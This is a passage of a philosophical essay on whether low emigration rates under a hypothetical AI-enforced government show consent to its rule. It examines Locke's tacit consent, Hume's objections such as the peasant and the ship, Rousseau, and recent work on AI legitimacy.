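# Does staying show consent? Locke, Hume and low exit rates under AI-enforced rule

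## The question: what can be inferred when few people leave

Consent theory, in political philosophy, is the view that a government may rule only people who have agreed to its rule. But most people are born under their government and never agree to its rule. In the late seventeenth century, John Locke answered that anyone who lives in a territory tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume replied in the eighteenth century that a poor peasant who cannot afford to leave has not chosen to stay.

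Locke and Hume had ordinary states in mind. Their disagreement takes a new form if AI systems come to enforce a government's rules. Suppose such a government lets anyone leave, but its exit rate, the share of residents who leave in a given period, is very low. When people question its right to rule, its defenders can cite that low rate. Whether this is a good reply depends on what a low exit rate is evidence of.

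### Authority and obligation

Political authority is a government's moral right to make and enforce rules, as distinct from its power to do so. A gang that controls a neighbourhood can make shopkeepers pay, but nobody thinks they owe it the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) also distinguishes authority from a more similar case, in which a state keeps order and people generally obey its rules because many of them believe it has the right to rule. Such a state may still lack authority, because that belief can be false.

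Force can be morally justified without giving those who use it authority over the people they coerce. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives the example of an army that occupies a territory in a just war. The army may be justified in coercing the inhabitants, yet they may have no duty to obey it and may even be justified in trying to escape. Consent theorists want to explain how residents could come to have a duty to obey.

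Political obligation is a moral duty to obey a government's laws because they are its laws. It differs from legal obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) points out that people under a tyranny have legal obligations to pay taxes and drive in certain ways, but that this only describes their legal system. It leaves open whether they do wrong by disobeying. The duty not to murder isn't a political obligation either, because it would hold without any statute. The hard cases are rules that bind only because someone enacted them, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour where 60 would have worked as well. Most theorists accept that other moral reasons can outweigh political obligation.

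### Three kinds of consent

Express consent is agreement given in words or by an act whose recognised purpose is to agree. For example, a student expressly consents by raising a hand when a tutor asks who is willing to have an extra class. In politics the usual example is an oath of citizenship, which few native-born citizens take.

Tacit consent is actual agreement shown by conduct or silence rather than by express words. The standard example comes from the philosopher A. John Simmons, a critic of Locke, whose 1976 paper is summarized in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. A company's chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. If everyone heard the question and could easily have objected, the members have agreed to Tuesday as surely as if they had voted for it.

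Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions, whether or not they have given it. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) opens with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's permission for one. This patient cannot give it, but she surely would if she were awake, and that seems to make the transfusion permissible. Perhaps a state similarly has authority over people who never agreed to it because they would have agreed had they been rational.

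Tacit and hypothetical consent are easily confused, but only tacit consent involves doing something, as the silent board members did and the patient did not. Enoch sets out two standard objections to giving hypothetical consent any moral weight. The first is that consent is a power to change who may do what to whom, and that power has no effect until someone uses it. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the explanation. If the patient would agree because she wants to go on living, her wish to live is already a reason to treat her. Likewise, if rational people would accept a state because the alternative is chaos, avoiding chaos already justifies the state.

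Enoch does not think these objections succeed everywhere. He argues that hypothetical consent can address one reason we care about consent, which is that what happens to a person should fit her own deep commitments. It cannot address another, which is that she should have the final say. Consent theorists of government mostly care about the final say, so this concession helps a defender of the AI-enforced government less than it might seem to. A low exit rate is also weak evidence of hypothetical consent, because hypothetical consent depends on what people would accept with full information and decent alternatives, and the people who stay may have had neither.

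### The supposed order and the inference

An AI-enforced order is a political order whose rules are applied and protected by AI systems that residents cannot in practice resist. Imagine one with ten million residents, where AI systems keep the identity records, issue the permits, detect offences and impose the penalties. Every resident has a legal right to leave. Over ten years, about 100,000 people, or one in a hundred, do so, and the other 9.9 million stay. The example leaves open whether the rules are good, who writes them, and whether the residents are happy.

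The steps below reconstruct an argument that a defender of the order might make, so that it is easier to test.

1. Residents may leave.
2. Few of them do.
3. So the rest prefer to stay.
4. So the rest consent to the order.
5. So the order has authority over them.

Each step can fail while the others hold. For example, a legal right to leave is of little use to someone whom no other country will admit, or whose exit permit takes nine years to arrive. If only 200,000 residents could in practice leave, then half of them did, and the one per cent exit rate is misleading.

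Even an accurate count of departures can mislead. It leaves out people who applied to leave and gave up, and people whom a neighbouring state turned back at the border. Locke's view (the residence theory, for short) is a claim about adults, so it is not obvious that the count should include children, who go where their parents go. In an AI-enforced order, the systems that apply the rules would probably also produce the migration statistics.

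The move from staying to preferring looks like common sense, and a little notation shows how much it assumes. Let *V* be how good a resident thinks her life in the order is, *W* how good she thinks life outside would be once she had settled there, and *C* the exit cost, meaning everything she must give up or risk in order to leave, such as money, ties, language and safety. If she weighs these things sensibly, she leaves only when

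*W* − *C* > *V*.

So a resident who stays has shown that *V* ≥ *W* − *C*. The defender would like to conclude that *V* ≥ *W*, meaning that she thinks life in the order is at least as good as life elsewhere. That follows only if leaving involves no loss or hardship for her (*C* = 0). She does prefer to stay, but only in the sense that she would rather stay than go through what leaving requires. People in prison camps with electric fences also prefer to stay in that sense.

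Even if she really does like it there, it doesn't follow that she has consented. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act, and holds that only the act matters for political obligation. Either can occur without the other. A board member who hates early mornings but keeps quiet out of embarrassment has consented to the Tuesday meeting, while a colleague who would have been delighted with Tuesday but was out of the room when the chairman asked has not consented. Simmons also thinks philosophers have often mistaken for consent behaviour that only indicates a person would agree if asked. Living somewhere contentedly could easily be behaviour of that kind.

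The step from preference to consent is open to dispute, but it is not a plain mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a reading on which a person who stays voluntarily and benefits from other people's obedience knows, or ought to know, that they expect her to obey too. They can then reasonably take her staying as a commitment. This reading applies only to people whose residence is voluntary, so it depends on the earlier steps in the inference.

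The last step, from consent to authority, can fail even if every resident has signed an agreement. Many philosophers hold that consent to slavery creates no obligation, however sincere it is, and Locke denied that consent could empower a government to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects. The step may also fail if whoever asks for consent isn't entitled to ask. Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, varied the boardroom story so that a window washer swings in, proposes the new meeting time and calls for objections. The board's silence commits it to nothing, because a window washer has no standing to put proposals to a board. A government that tells people to object by leaving "its" territory seems to assume the standing that their consent was supposed to provide. Locke has an answer, since he traced a government's standing to an original agreement among its founders, and tacit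 consent only brought later arrivals under it. An order that AI systems had imposed by force would have no such agreement.

Even if a low exit rate doesn't show consent, the order could still have authority. Hume thought people had a duty to obey governments because governments are useful, and that this duty had little to do with consent. A defender of the order could say the same, but that argument would rest on the order's benefits rather than its exit rate.

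### Three rival explanations

Few people may leave because the order is a good place to live, but three other explanations also fit a low exit rate. Under costly departure, people who would otherwise leave stay because *C* is high. Under dependence, people have come to rely on the order, which has made life outside worse or impossible and so lowered *W*. Under engineered contentment, the order has made residents satisfied by shaping what they want or believe, which raises *V* as they judge it. The boundary between *C* and *W* is partly a choice about how to count losses, since losing access to medicine by leaving, for example, could count under either. All four explanations could be true at once, of different residents or of the same one.

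Difficulty leaving, dependence and engineered contentment weaken the inference from staying to consent in different ways. When leaving is difficult, people may stay even though they would prefer to go. With dependence or engineered contentment, a resident may really prefer to stay, and she may be right that life inside is better for her, given what has happened to her or to her prospects outside. The doubt is then whether a preference with that history can support a claim of consent. A survey asking residents whether they wanted to leave might help detect the first problem, but it would do much less to reveal the other two.

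### AI in government now

No existing state fits the supposed case, but some governments have begun to deal with citizens through AI. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents*, describe Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out government services through a chat window, and similar projects in Abu Dhabi and Estonia. These projects provide services and are far from irresistible enforcement. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) describes algorithmic systems that go further, allocating welfare and determining legal status. It calls such functions "acts of rule" and argues that authority over them requires communities with the standing to consent, contest or refuse.

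Governing well is different from having the right to govern. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, by which Abiri means the widespread belief among those subject to power that it is rightful. A low exit rate might be some evidence that people hold this belief, but not that the AI actually has the right to govern.

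Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that artificial general intelligence could push societies towards either a "despotic Leviathan", by strengthening state surveillance and control, or a state too weak to govern. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests a prospective superintelligent authority with a bounded mandate against six standards drawn from political theory and AI safety, and finds structural failures on four. Rost relies in part on the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing better than other people does not make anyone their boss.

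Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, connect consent and exit most directly. They set out what Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick each require for legitimacy and for express, tacit and hypothetical consent, and find that AI in public administration falls short of all five philosophers' standards. On their reading, the five disagree sharply about tacit consent. Hobbes counts continued obedience as consent even when necessity compels it, while Rousseau gives passive acceptance no weight. Locke counts using a government's territory and services as consent, but people can withdraw that consent by leaving.

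They think AI does particular damage to Locke's version. It presupposes a feasible right of exit, they argue, and people lose that right when they cannot take part in society without AI-run public services such as automated tax filing, digital identity checks and algorithmic welfare. Meaningful exit is then "effectively nullified", and merely living somewhere or using a service is not enough to bind anyone. Since opting out is impractical, they propose safeguards that approximate the conditions for consent, such as a period in which citizens can review and challenge new algorithmic tax rules before they take effect.

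Chung and Schiff's argument is persuasive about refusing a service but less so about leaving a country, and they tend to treat the two as the same. A citizen who cannot avoid the digital identity system at home may still be able to emigrate, and Locke's theory depends on that kind of exit. They do say that realistic alternatives to staying are rare, but people raised that objection long before AI.

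Their claim is also narrower than the supposed case. They write about public administration as it now is, and they treat AI systems as structures through which people and institutions exercise power rather than as agents. They compare theories and give illustrations, but they do not measure how many people leave or try to. Extending their argument to an AI-enforced order requires adding a premise that is not theirs, namely that residents would need the order's own systems to leave. If selling a flat, moving savings abroad and getting a travel document all required the same digital identity, a resident could not refuse the identity service even by emigrating, because she would have to use it to leave.

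## Locke's view: living in a territory is tacit consent

The argument that people agree to a government by staying is about two thousand years older than Locke. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in an Athenian prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito offers to pay for his escape. Socrates declines and explains why by imagining the laws of Athens arguing their case to him.

The Laws tell Socrates that any Athenian who has grown up and seen how the city works may take his property and leave for a colony or a foreign city. Someone who knows how Athens administers justice and stays anyway has entered an "implied contract" to do as the Laws command. They add that nobody forced or deceived Socrates, and that he had seventy years to think it over, though seventy was his whole age and so includes years before he was old enough to choose. He often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete and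 could have moved to either. At his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty, but he claimed to prefer death.

Socrates is an unusually good case for this argument. Apart from military service, he had left the city only once, to see the games at the Isthmus. He had children in Athens and showed no curiosity about other states. The Laws say that he acknowledged the agreement more than any other Athenian did, which implies that the argument is weaker for some of the others. They also say that he left the city no more often than the lame, the blind and the maimed. The comparison is odd, since a lame man may spend his life in Athens because he can't walk to Megara, in which case his staying is no evidence that he likes the laws.

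Besides the contract, the Laws claim obedience as Socrates's parents and teachers, and they say he was free to persuade them that their commands were unjust. The contract they describe requires him to accept the city's sentence even if it is wrong. Like the Laws, Locke thought that conduct can amount to agreement. But he denied that anyone is born a subject, and he held that there are limits on what a person can agree to.

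### From the father's land to the highway

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the premise that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can make them subject to a government. One objection is that everyone is already born under a government and so isn't free to found a new one. Locke replies that if this were true, there could be only one lawful government in the world, and his opponents would have to show which one it is.

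Locke argues in section 116 that ancestors cannot give away their descendants' freedom. A promise obliges whoever made it, but a father cannot promise on behalf of his son, who will be as free as the father once he grows up. A father can, however, leave his son land on conditions. Commonwealths do not let pieces of their territory break away, Locke explains in section 117, so a son can ordinarily keep his father's estate only by becoming a member of the same society. Sons join "separately in their turns", as each comes of age, and never all together, so people overlook this and conclude that they were born subjects.

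In section 118, Locke argues from how governments behave that a child is born a subject of no country and may choose one when he grows up. His example is a child born in France to English parents. Locke says the child is not automatically the king of England's subject, because he needs permission to enjoy an English subject's privileges. The child is not the king of France's subject either, because his father is free to take him away.

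This explains why people might not notice consent if it occurred, but it is weak evidence that it does occur. The people who overlook the sons' consent presumably include the sons, and it would be strange for them to agree to something while believing they had no choice about it. The appeal to practice is also weaker now, because states commonly treat children as citizens from birth.

Locke's best-known claim about tacit consent is in section 119. He argues that anyone who has "any possessions, or enjoyment" of any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to that government, and must obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. His examples include owning a hereditary estate, taking "a lodging only for a week" and "barely travelling freely on the highway". He adds that simply being within the territory is, in effect, enough.

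Locke's view is wider than the residence theory, since someone who is only passing through also consents. The Laws' argument in *Crito* depends on Socrates having been able to leave, whereas Locke's traveller consents by using the road, even if he is using it to emigrate. The exit rate therefore doesn't show how far those who stay have consented. If 40 per cent of the residents of a lawful Lockean state left next year, the rest would have consented just as much as if everyone had stayed.

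In section 120, Locke bases his claim that using a road counts as consent on an argument about land. People set up a government to secure their property, and Locke thinks it would be contradictory to join for that purpose while keeping one's own land outside the government's jurisdiction. So the founders placed their land under the government along with themselves, for as long as the commonwealth lasts. Whoever acquires the land later, by inheritance, purchase or permission, takes it on condition of submitting to that government. Similarly, someone who buys a house today may have to respect a neighbour's existing right to walk across the garden.

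According to section 121, the government has direct jurisdiction only over the land, and has authority over the owner only while he lives on it and enjoys it, so his duty to obey ends when that enjoyment ends. An owner who has given only tacit consent may sell the land or give it away, and then join another commonwealth or agree with others to begin a new one *in vacuis locis* (in empty places), wherever they can find land "free and unpossessed".

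The empty places matter because without them a person who objects to every existing government can only move from one to another. Locke doesn't say where they are. Earlier in the chapter he cites a report by José de Acosta that many parts of America had no government, but it also describes the people who lived there. Locke also says that small commonwealths multiplied "as long as there was room enough", which suggests that the empty places could run out.

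Mack, in *The Essential John Locke*, argues that the point about land makes residents' consent unnecessary. He imagines that Abe invites Bea to spend the evening at his house, and that on arriving she takes off all her clothes. Abe tells her that she can stay only if she gets dressed. Bea then has to dress or leave because the house is Abe's, whether or not she agrees that he may set conditions. In the same way, if a government has rights over a territory, those rights already justify its demand for obedience. And since the government got those rights from the founders' agreement, today's residents must obey because of something their ancestors agreed to, which is what Locke set out to deny.

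Locke can partly reply that the ancestors attached a condition to the land, so their descendants can escape it by giving up the land. They could not escape an obligation attached to them by birth. But this doesn't restore the role of consent. Suppose Bea stays and announces that she rejects Abe's rule. If the house is his, she must still get dressed. Similarly, on Locke's account, a resident who kept announcing that she did not consent would still have to obey until she left. That looks more like a rule about using land than an agreement.

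### Subjects who are not members

Locke holds that tacit consent obliges a person to obey a territory's laws while he is there, but readers often miss that it "makes not a man a member of that society" (section 122). He compares the resident to someone who stays for a time with another man's family and has to follow the rules of the house, but doesn't become one of the family. Foreigners who spend their whole lives in a country owe its government obedience "even in conscience", but only an express promise can make them members.

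Express consent also binds a person to remain a subject for life, unless the government collapses or a public act releases him. The right to leave therefore belongs only to people who have not expressly consented.

This makes it awkward to cite Locke in support of an argument from low exit rates. If most residents have consented only tacitly, their staying shows at most that they have the obligations of a long-term guest. If most have consented expressly, they have no right to leave, and a low exit rate may show only that they keep their promises.

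### What people cannot agree to

Locke also holds that consent cannot create some kinds of power. In section 23 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that a person has no power over his own life, and that "No body can give more power than he has himself." A person therefore cannot agree to put himself under another's "absolute, arbitrary power". In section 135, Locke extends this argument to legislatures. A legislature has only the powers that members of society could give it by consent, and none of them had arbitrary power over his own life, or anyone else's, to give.

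Locke rejects arbitrary power, but he accepts that power may sometimes have to be absolute. In his example, a general can hang a soldier for disobeying a desperate order, because the army needs obedience to survive. The general still cannot take a farthing of the soldier's money, because the army's survival doesn't depend on it.

Many readers will reject the premise that people have no right to end their own lives, but Locke gives a second argument in section 137 that does not depend on it. Even if people could hand over absolute arbitrary power, he says, we cannot suppose that they would intend to, because it would leave them worse off than they were without a government. He thinks it much worse to face the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than that of 100,000 separate men. This argument is about how to interpret what people do. Renting a room for a week is at best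 an ambiguous sign of agreement, and it would be unreasonable to interpret it as an agreement that no sensible person would make.

Locke then considers people living under a government imposed by force. In section 186 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that a promise extorted by force does not bind, any more than a thief gains a right to my purse because I hand it to him at gunpoint. In section 192, he applies this to the descendants of a conquered people. No government has a right to their obedience unless they have freely consented, and we cannot suppose that they have until they are in "a full state of liberty" to choose their rulers and form of government, or failing that have secure property and standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely consented. Either way, Locke requires some actual and free consent. He thinks the Greek Christians under Turkish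 rule, for example, could justly throw it off whenever they had the opportunity.

This seems to contradict section 119. Those Greeks had homes in Turkish territory and travelled on its roads, and Locke says there that people who do such things under "any government" tacitly consent. Locke's argument about land may reconcile the two passages. Enjoying land counts as submission because the founders put the land under the government by agreement. Locke says a conqueror never had a title to the land, so he cannot make submission a condition of enjoying it. If this reading is right, the highway example presupposes a government that already has a right to rule, and people's presence on the highway cannot give it that right.

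These limits answer part of Hume's case. Locke claims that governments with peaceful beginnings arose from consent, and he complains that people have mistaken force of arms for consent in the others. He also says in the *Second Treatise of Government* that a usurper "can never have right on his side". Locke therefore already accepts the point a critic makes by listing conquests and coups, although accepting it means that a great many governments may have no authority.

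Hume's poor peasant is a harder case for Locke. Suppose his government is lawful, its founders agreed to it, and he cannot afford to go abroad. Nobody is threatening him with force, so Locke's passages about force do not cover him. Locke writes in section 121 that a man who has given up his land is "at liberty" to go, but this only means that he would break no duty by going. Locke could reply that the peasant owes no more than a guest does. But Locke's guest is staying in a house where he "found it convenient to abide for some time", while the peasant was born in the country and cannot leave. I don't see an answer to that in these passages.

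### Disputes about what Locke meant

Scholars disagree about who, in Locke's England, would have counted as a member. The historian John Dunn complained that Locke never makes clear what express consent is, and called this "a damaging lacuna". Dunn suggested that it might consist in a settled disposition to identify oneself as a member, so that native-born English people who stayed in England would qualify. Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, thinks the answer is simpler, and that express consent is consent in words. His evidence is how earlier writers used the term. Hobbes defined express signs of contract as words that the speaker understands, and Samuel Pufendorf, whose work Locke admired, listed speaking and writing. (Pufendorf also listed nodding, so "in words" may be slightly too narrow.)

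Russell points out that Dunn's suggestion would, oddly, take away the right to emigrate from any native who did not leave on coming of age, because express consent binds for life. In Russell's view, most natives are like resident foreigners, who must obey the laws but may leave. This reading fits section 122 better than Dunn's, because Locke says there that living quietly under a country's laws does not make anyone a member, but it leaves open how many members there were. Russell agrees with Dunn that Locke may have had oaths of allegiance in mind, but concedes that Locke never says when people are supposed to give express consent.

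Russell also finds an inconsistency over inheritance. Sections 116 and 117 imply that a son must become a member to inherit land, which would require express consent, whereas sections 120 and 121 require only tacit consent from anyone who acquires land, by whatever means. Under the stricter rule, a man who inherited a farm could never leave the commonwealth, while a neighbour who bought one could. Russell would disregard the stricter rule as a mistake. Locke wanted to stop sons from seceding with their fathers' land, and tacit consent is enough for that.

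Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, offers a more lawyerly reading. He holds that express consent arises chiefly from seeking to vote, and that tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. Locke's wording gives this some support. In section 119 he asks what we should look upon as tacit consent, and in section 192 he writes about what we may suppose, although his phrase "doth thereby give his tacit consent" sounds less like a presumption. If Davis is right, a resident who stays would have to prove that she did not consent, and it seems natural to let her do so by showing that she had no money or nowhere to go. That would bring Locke much closer to Hume. Davis, who is replying to Simmons, admits that the theory he finds in Locke fails all four tests that philosophers commonly set for an account of the duty to obey, but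 he concludes that the tests are too strict.

Pitkin's *Obligation and Consent* (1966) moves further away from actual consent. On the doctrine she describes, what matters is whether you ought to consent to a government, not whether you have. This reading of Locke is understandable. As Mack notes, if being in a territory is consent, then every government has always had the consent of everyone in its territory, yet Locke says that many governments lack it. Something else must separate governments that have consent from those that lack it, and the quality of the government is an obvious candidate.

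Mack himself proposes to drop consent for most purposes, because people have a natural duty to respect each other's rights and should obey laws that spell out and protect those rights. He thinks taxes are an exception. If Cici stops Dee from robbing Bea and then sends Bea a bill, Bea doesn't have to pay it, because she never agreed to. A government that protects people and then taxes them seems to be in Cici's position unless they have agreed to pay.

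Section 192 is a problem for Pitkin's reading. Locke says there that a conquered people may throw off the government until their rulers put them under one that they "willingly and of choice consent to", not merely until their rulers govern well. He also asks for standing laws, which are partly a matter of good government, but he wants the people or their representatives to have consented to those too.

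### Rousseau's footnote

Jean-Jacques Rousseau repeats the claim about residence in *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He says the founding agreement needs unanimous consent, and anyone who opposes it is left out, as a foreigner among citizens. But once the state exists, "residence constitutes consent". Chung and Schiff's summary that Rousseau gives passive acceptance no weight is too strong for this passage.

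Rousseau restricts the claim to free states in a footnote. Elsewhere, he writes, "family, goods, lack of a refuge, necessity, or violence" may keep a man in a country against his will, so his living there no longer shows by itself that he consents to the social contract or to its violation. The mention of violation covers a case that Locke's discussion of tacit consent leaves aside, in which someone settles under a good government and still lives there after it has turned bad.

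Rousseau's list is also much broader than Locke's concern with force, and it would include Hume's peasant if the peasant's country were not free. But family, property and poverty keep people in free states too, and Rousseau doesn't explain in the footnote why they would undermine consent only in unfree ones. Perhaps he assumed that a free state would let people take their families and goods with them, or that few people would want to leave one.

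Whatever he had in mind, his restriction means that we must know a state is free, from some other evidence, before we can treat people's staying as consent. The same is true of Locke if his highway example presupposes a lawful government. A government therefore cannot use its low exit rate to prove that it is free or lawful.

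## Hume's view: the peasant who cannot leave has not chosen

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), goes further than Rousseau and denies that residence shows consent, even in free countries. His essay is about the theories behind Britain's two parties. The Tories traced government to God, which made resistance close to sacrilege, while the Whigs traced it to a contract under which subjects kept a right to resist.

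*David Hume's Theory of the State* (2026) reads Hume as treating both theories as fictions that people use to justify power. This fits his account of modern states but is too strong for the earliest ones. Hume thinks the first people to accept a ruler really did consent, because one man could never have subdued a multitude by strength. He denies that their agreement still has any authority after so many conquests and changes of government. Almost every government on record, he says, began in usurpation or conquest. Even in the Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people changed the royal succession for nearly ten million.

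Locke could accept most of this history, since he held that conquerors and usurpers have no right to rule. Hume's arguments about tacit consent are a bigger problem for him. Readers often treat these arguments as one, although they are objections to different things.

### People who think they were born subjects

One of Hume's arguments is that a person can consent tacitly only if he "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Most people think instead that they owe allegiance to a particular king because of where they were born, so it would be absurd to infer from their staying a choice that they themselves deny making.

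In *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume explains why the belief matters. A person can make a tacit promise through vaguer signs than words, but he must still will it, and nobody can do that without noticing. Locke had said that people overlook the consent of sons because each son gives it separately when he comes of age. On Hume's view, the son himself would have to notice his own consent, even if onlookers might not.

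As evidence, Hume says that most of the nation would think you very strange if you asked whether they had ever consented to their rulers. The economist Adam Smith made the same point in his lectures, printed in AdamSmithWorks' *Part I*. Smith says that if you ask a porter why he obeys the magistrate, he will tell you that it is right, that others do it, that he would be punished otherwise, or perhaps that disobedience is a sin, but he will never mention a contract.

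Hume also points to the law of treason. If allegiance came from consent, a young man whose first act as an adult was to take up arms against the king would have a good defence. He could not have bound himself as a child, and his rebellion shows that he doesn't intend to do so now. According to Hume, no rebel has ever pleaded this. The law also gives new adults no time in which they might tacitly consent, as it would have to in fairness if allegiance depended on consent.

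The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether consent requires much thought. It describes a board member who knows that silence will count as agreement to a Tuesday meeting, and who keeps quiet only because he doesn't want to anger his girlfriend in the group. He has surely consented, though he gives consent no thought. The example is convincing, but it also meets Hume's condition, because the man knows that he could object and that his objection would count. If he had believed that the company's rules already fixed the meeting for Tuesday, and that the chairman was only being polite, his silence would not have shown consent. Hume describes most residents as holding a similar belief about their government.

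But beliefs can change. Hume half admits this when he says that people, even in Holland and England, think of themselves as born subjects unless someone has "carefully inculcated" the contract theory. In *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, a defence of Locke's approach, Dietrich (2014) suggests that a state could formally ask its citizens whether they accept membership. Alternatively, it could tell them that it will treat continued residence as approval, so that nobody could claim not to know what staying meant.

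Asking citizens whether they consent would meet Hume's objection better than announcing that staying counts as consent. A citizen who answers yes has expressly agreed. The announcement only tells her how the state will interpret her staying. She may think that interpretation is wrong, and that she would have to obey either way.

But suppose that schools teach the residence theory to every child and the children believe it. Hume's argument about understanding then no longer applies to them, not even to a penniless farmhand among them who wrongly believes that he can leave whenever he likes. The farmhand still lacks the ability to leave.

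### The peasant and the ship

Hume asks whether a poor labourer has "a free choice to leave his country" when he speaks only his own language, knows only local customs and spends his small wages as he earns them. He compares the labourer to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and will die if he jumps off. We may as well say, Hume argues, that this man freely consents to the master's rule by remaining aboard. Hume's objection is that the man does not stay voluntarily, even though he may understand that the master treats staying as agreement.

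The comparison exaggerates the hardship of leaving, since a peasant who walks across a border faces hunger and isolation but usually not certain death. Even so, staying shows only that a person prefers it to what leaving involves. The passenger would rather obey the master than drown, and the peasant would rather obey the king than be destitute among strangers. We therefore learn only a little more from the peasant's staying than from the passenger's.

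Hume's argument gets weaker as leaving gets easier. A merchant with savings and good French may be free to go. If voluntary residence were all that consent required, Hume's argument would imply that only the rich had consented.

Hume's passenger was also kidnapped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this detail may influence our judgment more than it should, since few people think that a state necessarily wrongs someone by having jurisdiction over the place where she is born. It proposes changing the example so that the passenger is aboard involuntarily but through no fault of anyone on the ship. Hume's argument would still work if, for example, she had been born during a very long voyage. Her only alternative to the ship would still be the sea, and it would still be odd to say that she had agreed to the master's rule by not jumping.

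Smith tells the story differently in the lectures that AdamSmithWorks reproduces. Men carry someone onto a ship and wait until it is far from land to tell him that by being aboard he has contracted to obey the master. Smith doesn't mention drowning. His passenger can complain that he learned the terms too late to refuse them.

A more serious problem is that terrible alternatives do not normally cancel consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people agree to pay insurance premiums because they fear going without medical care, and a soldier who promises to lay down his arms in return for his life seems bound by his promise.

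Hume's own theory of promises makes this problem worse. Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), a course handout, pairs the ship example with a passage from the *Treatise* in which he says that force is not "essentially different from any other motive of hope or fear". Hume thinks that a dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a reasonable fee has to pay it, and that we feel differently about a promise to a robber only because of the public interest. He therefore can't easily say that the passenger's consent fails because the alternative was death.

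He could reply that the wounded man has made a promise, and we can argue about whether it binds him. The passenger has said nothing, so the question is whether he has promised at all. Suppose that a hundred passengers accept the master's authority and another hundred reject it. If leaving means drowning, all two hundred will stay, and we cannot tell from a man's presence on board whether he accepts that authority. On this reading, the ship example shows that staying can be worthless as evidence of consent, but leaves open whether frightened people can consent. This is easier to defend than Hume's own argument, which was about freedom.

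*Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) defends the residence theory by pointing out that a passenger who is glad to be aboard may be staying freely even though he could not get off.

### The prince who forbids emigration

Hume next considers rulers who don't let anyone leave. Under Tiberius, the Romans treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the ancient Muscovites prohibited all travel on pain of death. Hume thinks that if a prince saw many of his subjects "seized with the frenzy of migrating", he could justly stop them to keep his kingdom from emptying. Such a law would take away his subjects' freedom of choice, but Hume thinks it would be absurd to say that it released them all from their allegiance.

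Hume meant the ship to show that a poor man's residence isn't voluntary. Under a ban on leaving, nobody's residence is voluntary. If subjects owed obedience because they chose to stay, such a ban would end every subject's duty to obey at once. Hume thinks it plainly would not, so the duty must come from somewhere else.

Hume makes a similar point about the empty places where, according to Locke, people who disliked every existing government could found a new one. He says that settlers in an uninhabited region "might dream of recovering their native freedom", but that their old prince would still call them his subjects, and most people would agree with the prince.

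A Lockean can reply that a prince who locks his subjects in does forfeit their allegiance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to Locke, that even a properly founded government becomes illegitimate over time if it denies its citizens the right to leave or makes leaving very burdensome.

Hume also holds that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions, and opinion about emigration has changed since 1748. Many people now think that a government wrongs its subjects by imprisoning those who try to leave. Fewer would conclude that everyone in such a country may ignore its traffic laws, and Hume needs only for people to reject that conclusion. But the Lockean can reply here too that drivers have reasons of safety to keep to the same side of the road, whoever made the rule.

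### The usurper and the restored prince

In another of Hume's cases, a usurper drives out the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years. His troops are so disciplined and his garrisons so well placed that nobody rebels or even complains, although the people hate what he has done. Then the prince returns with an army from abroad, and the people welcome him joyfully. If living under a ruler amounts to tacit consent, the people consented to the usurper as much as they now consent to the prince.

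Hume is attacking the use of residence as evidence of consent. The numbers of residents and departures could be the same under the ruler people detested as under the one they wanted. Counting protests would not help, because there are none under the usurper. Hume explains earlier in the essay how this can happen. A usurper gives his enemies no chance to assemble, so none of them knows how many others there are, and even the men who carry out his orders may wish for his fall.

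Hume grants that the people willingly accept the prince. But they accept him because they think he is already their lawful sovereign by birth, and they don't imagine that their acceptance made him so. He says the same of dynasties that began in violence. After long enough, subjects willingly consent to such a family because they believe time has given it a title. Their consent depends on the supposed title, so it cannot have created that title.

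If Locke thought that residence counts as consent only under a lawful government, he can say that the people consented to the prince and never to the usurper. But then the prince's earlier title, not residence, distinguishes the two rulers.

Hume knows how these people feel only because he invented them. A real observer would hear only the cheering, and people have reason to cheer an army that has just marched into town even if they oppose it. But in some real cases, people show their loyalties despite the risk. Hume says the house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while support for its rivals seemed to grow daily. The royal family that lost the throne in 1688 still had supporters after almost everyone who had been an adult then had died. Hume's contemporaries blamed these supporters for backing a family that had justly lost its title, but did not claim that they had promised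 allegiance to the new kings by growing up under them.

### The foreigner and the silkworms

Hume accepts consent as a foundation of government and calls it "surely the best and most sacred of any" where it exists. But he thinks it has very seldom existed in any degree.

Hume's closest example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing about its ruler and laws. Unlike the peasant, he knows that the choice is his, and he had a home elsewhere (unless he is a refugee). He also had to do something unusual to come, whereas a native stays by doing nothing. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* similarly treats naturalised citizens as the most notable exception to the rule that people have not consented, and officials and soldiers who take oaths as other possible exceptions. However, these are cases of express consent.

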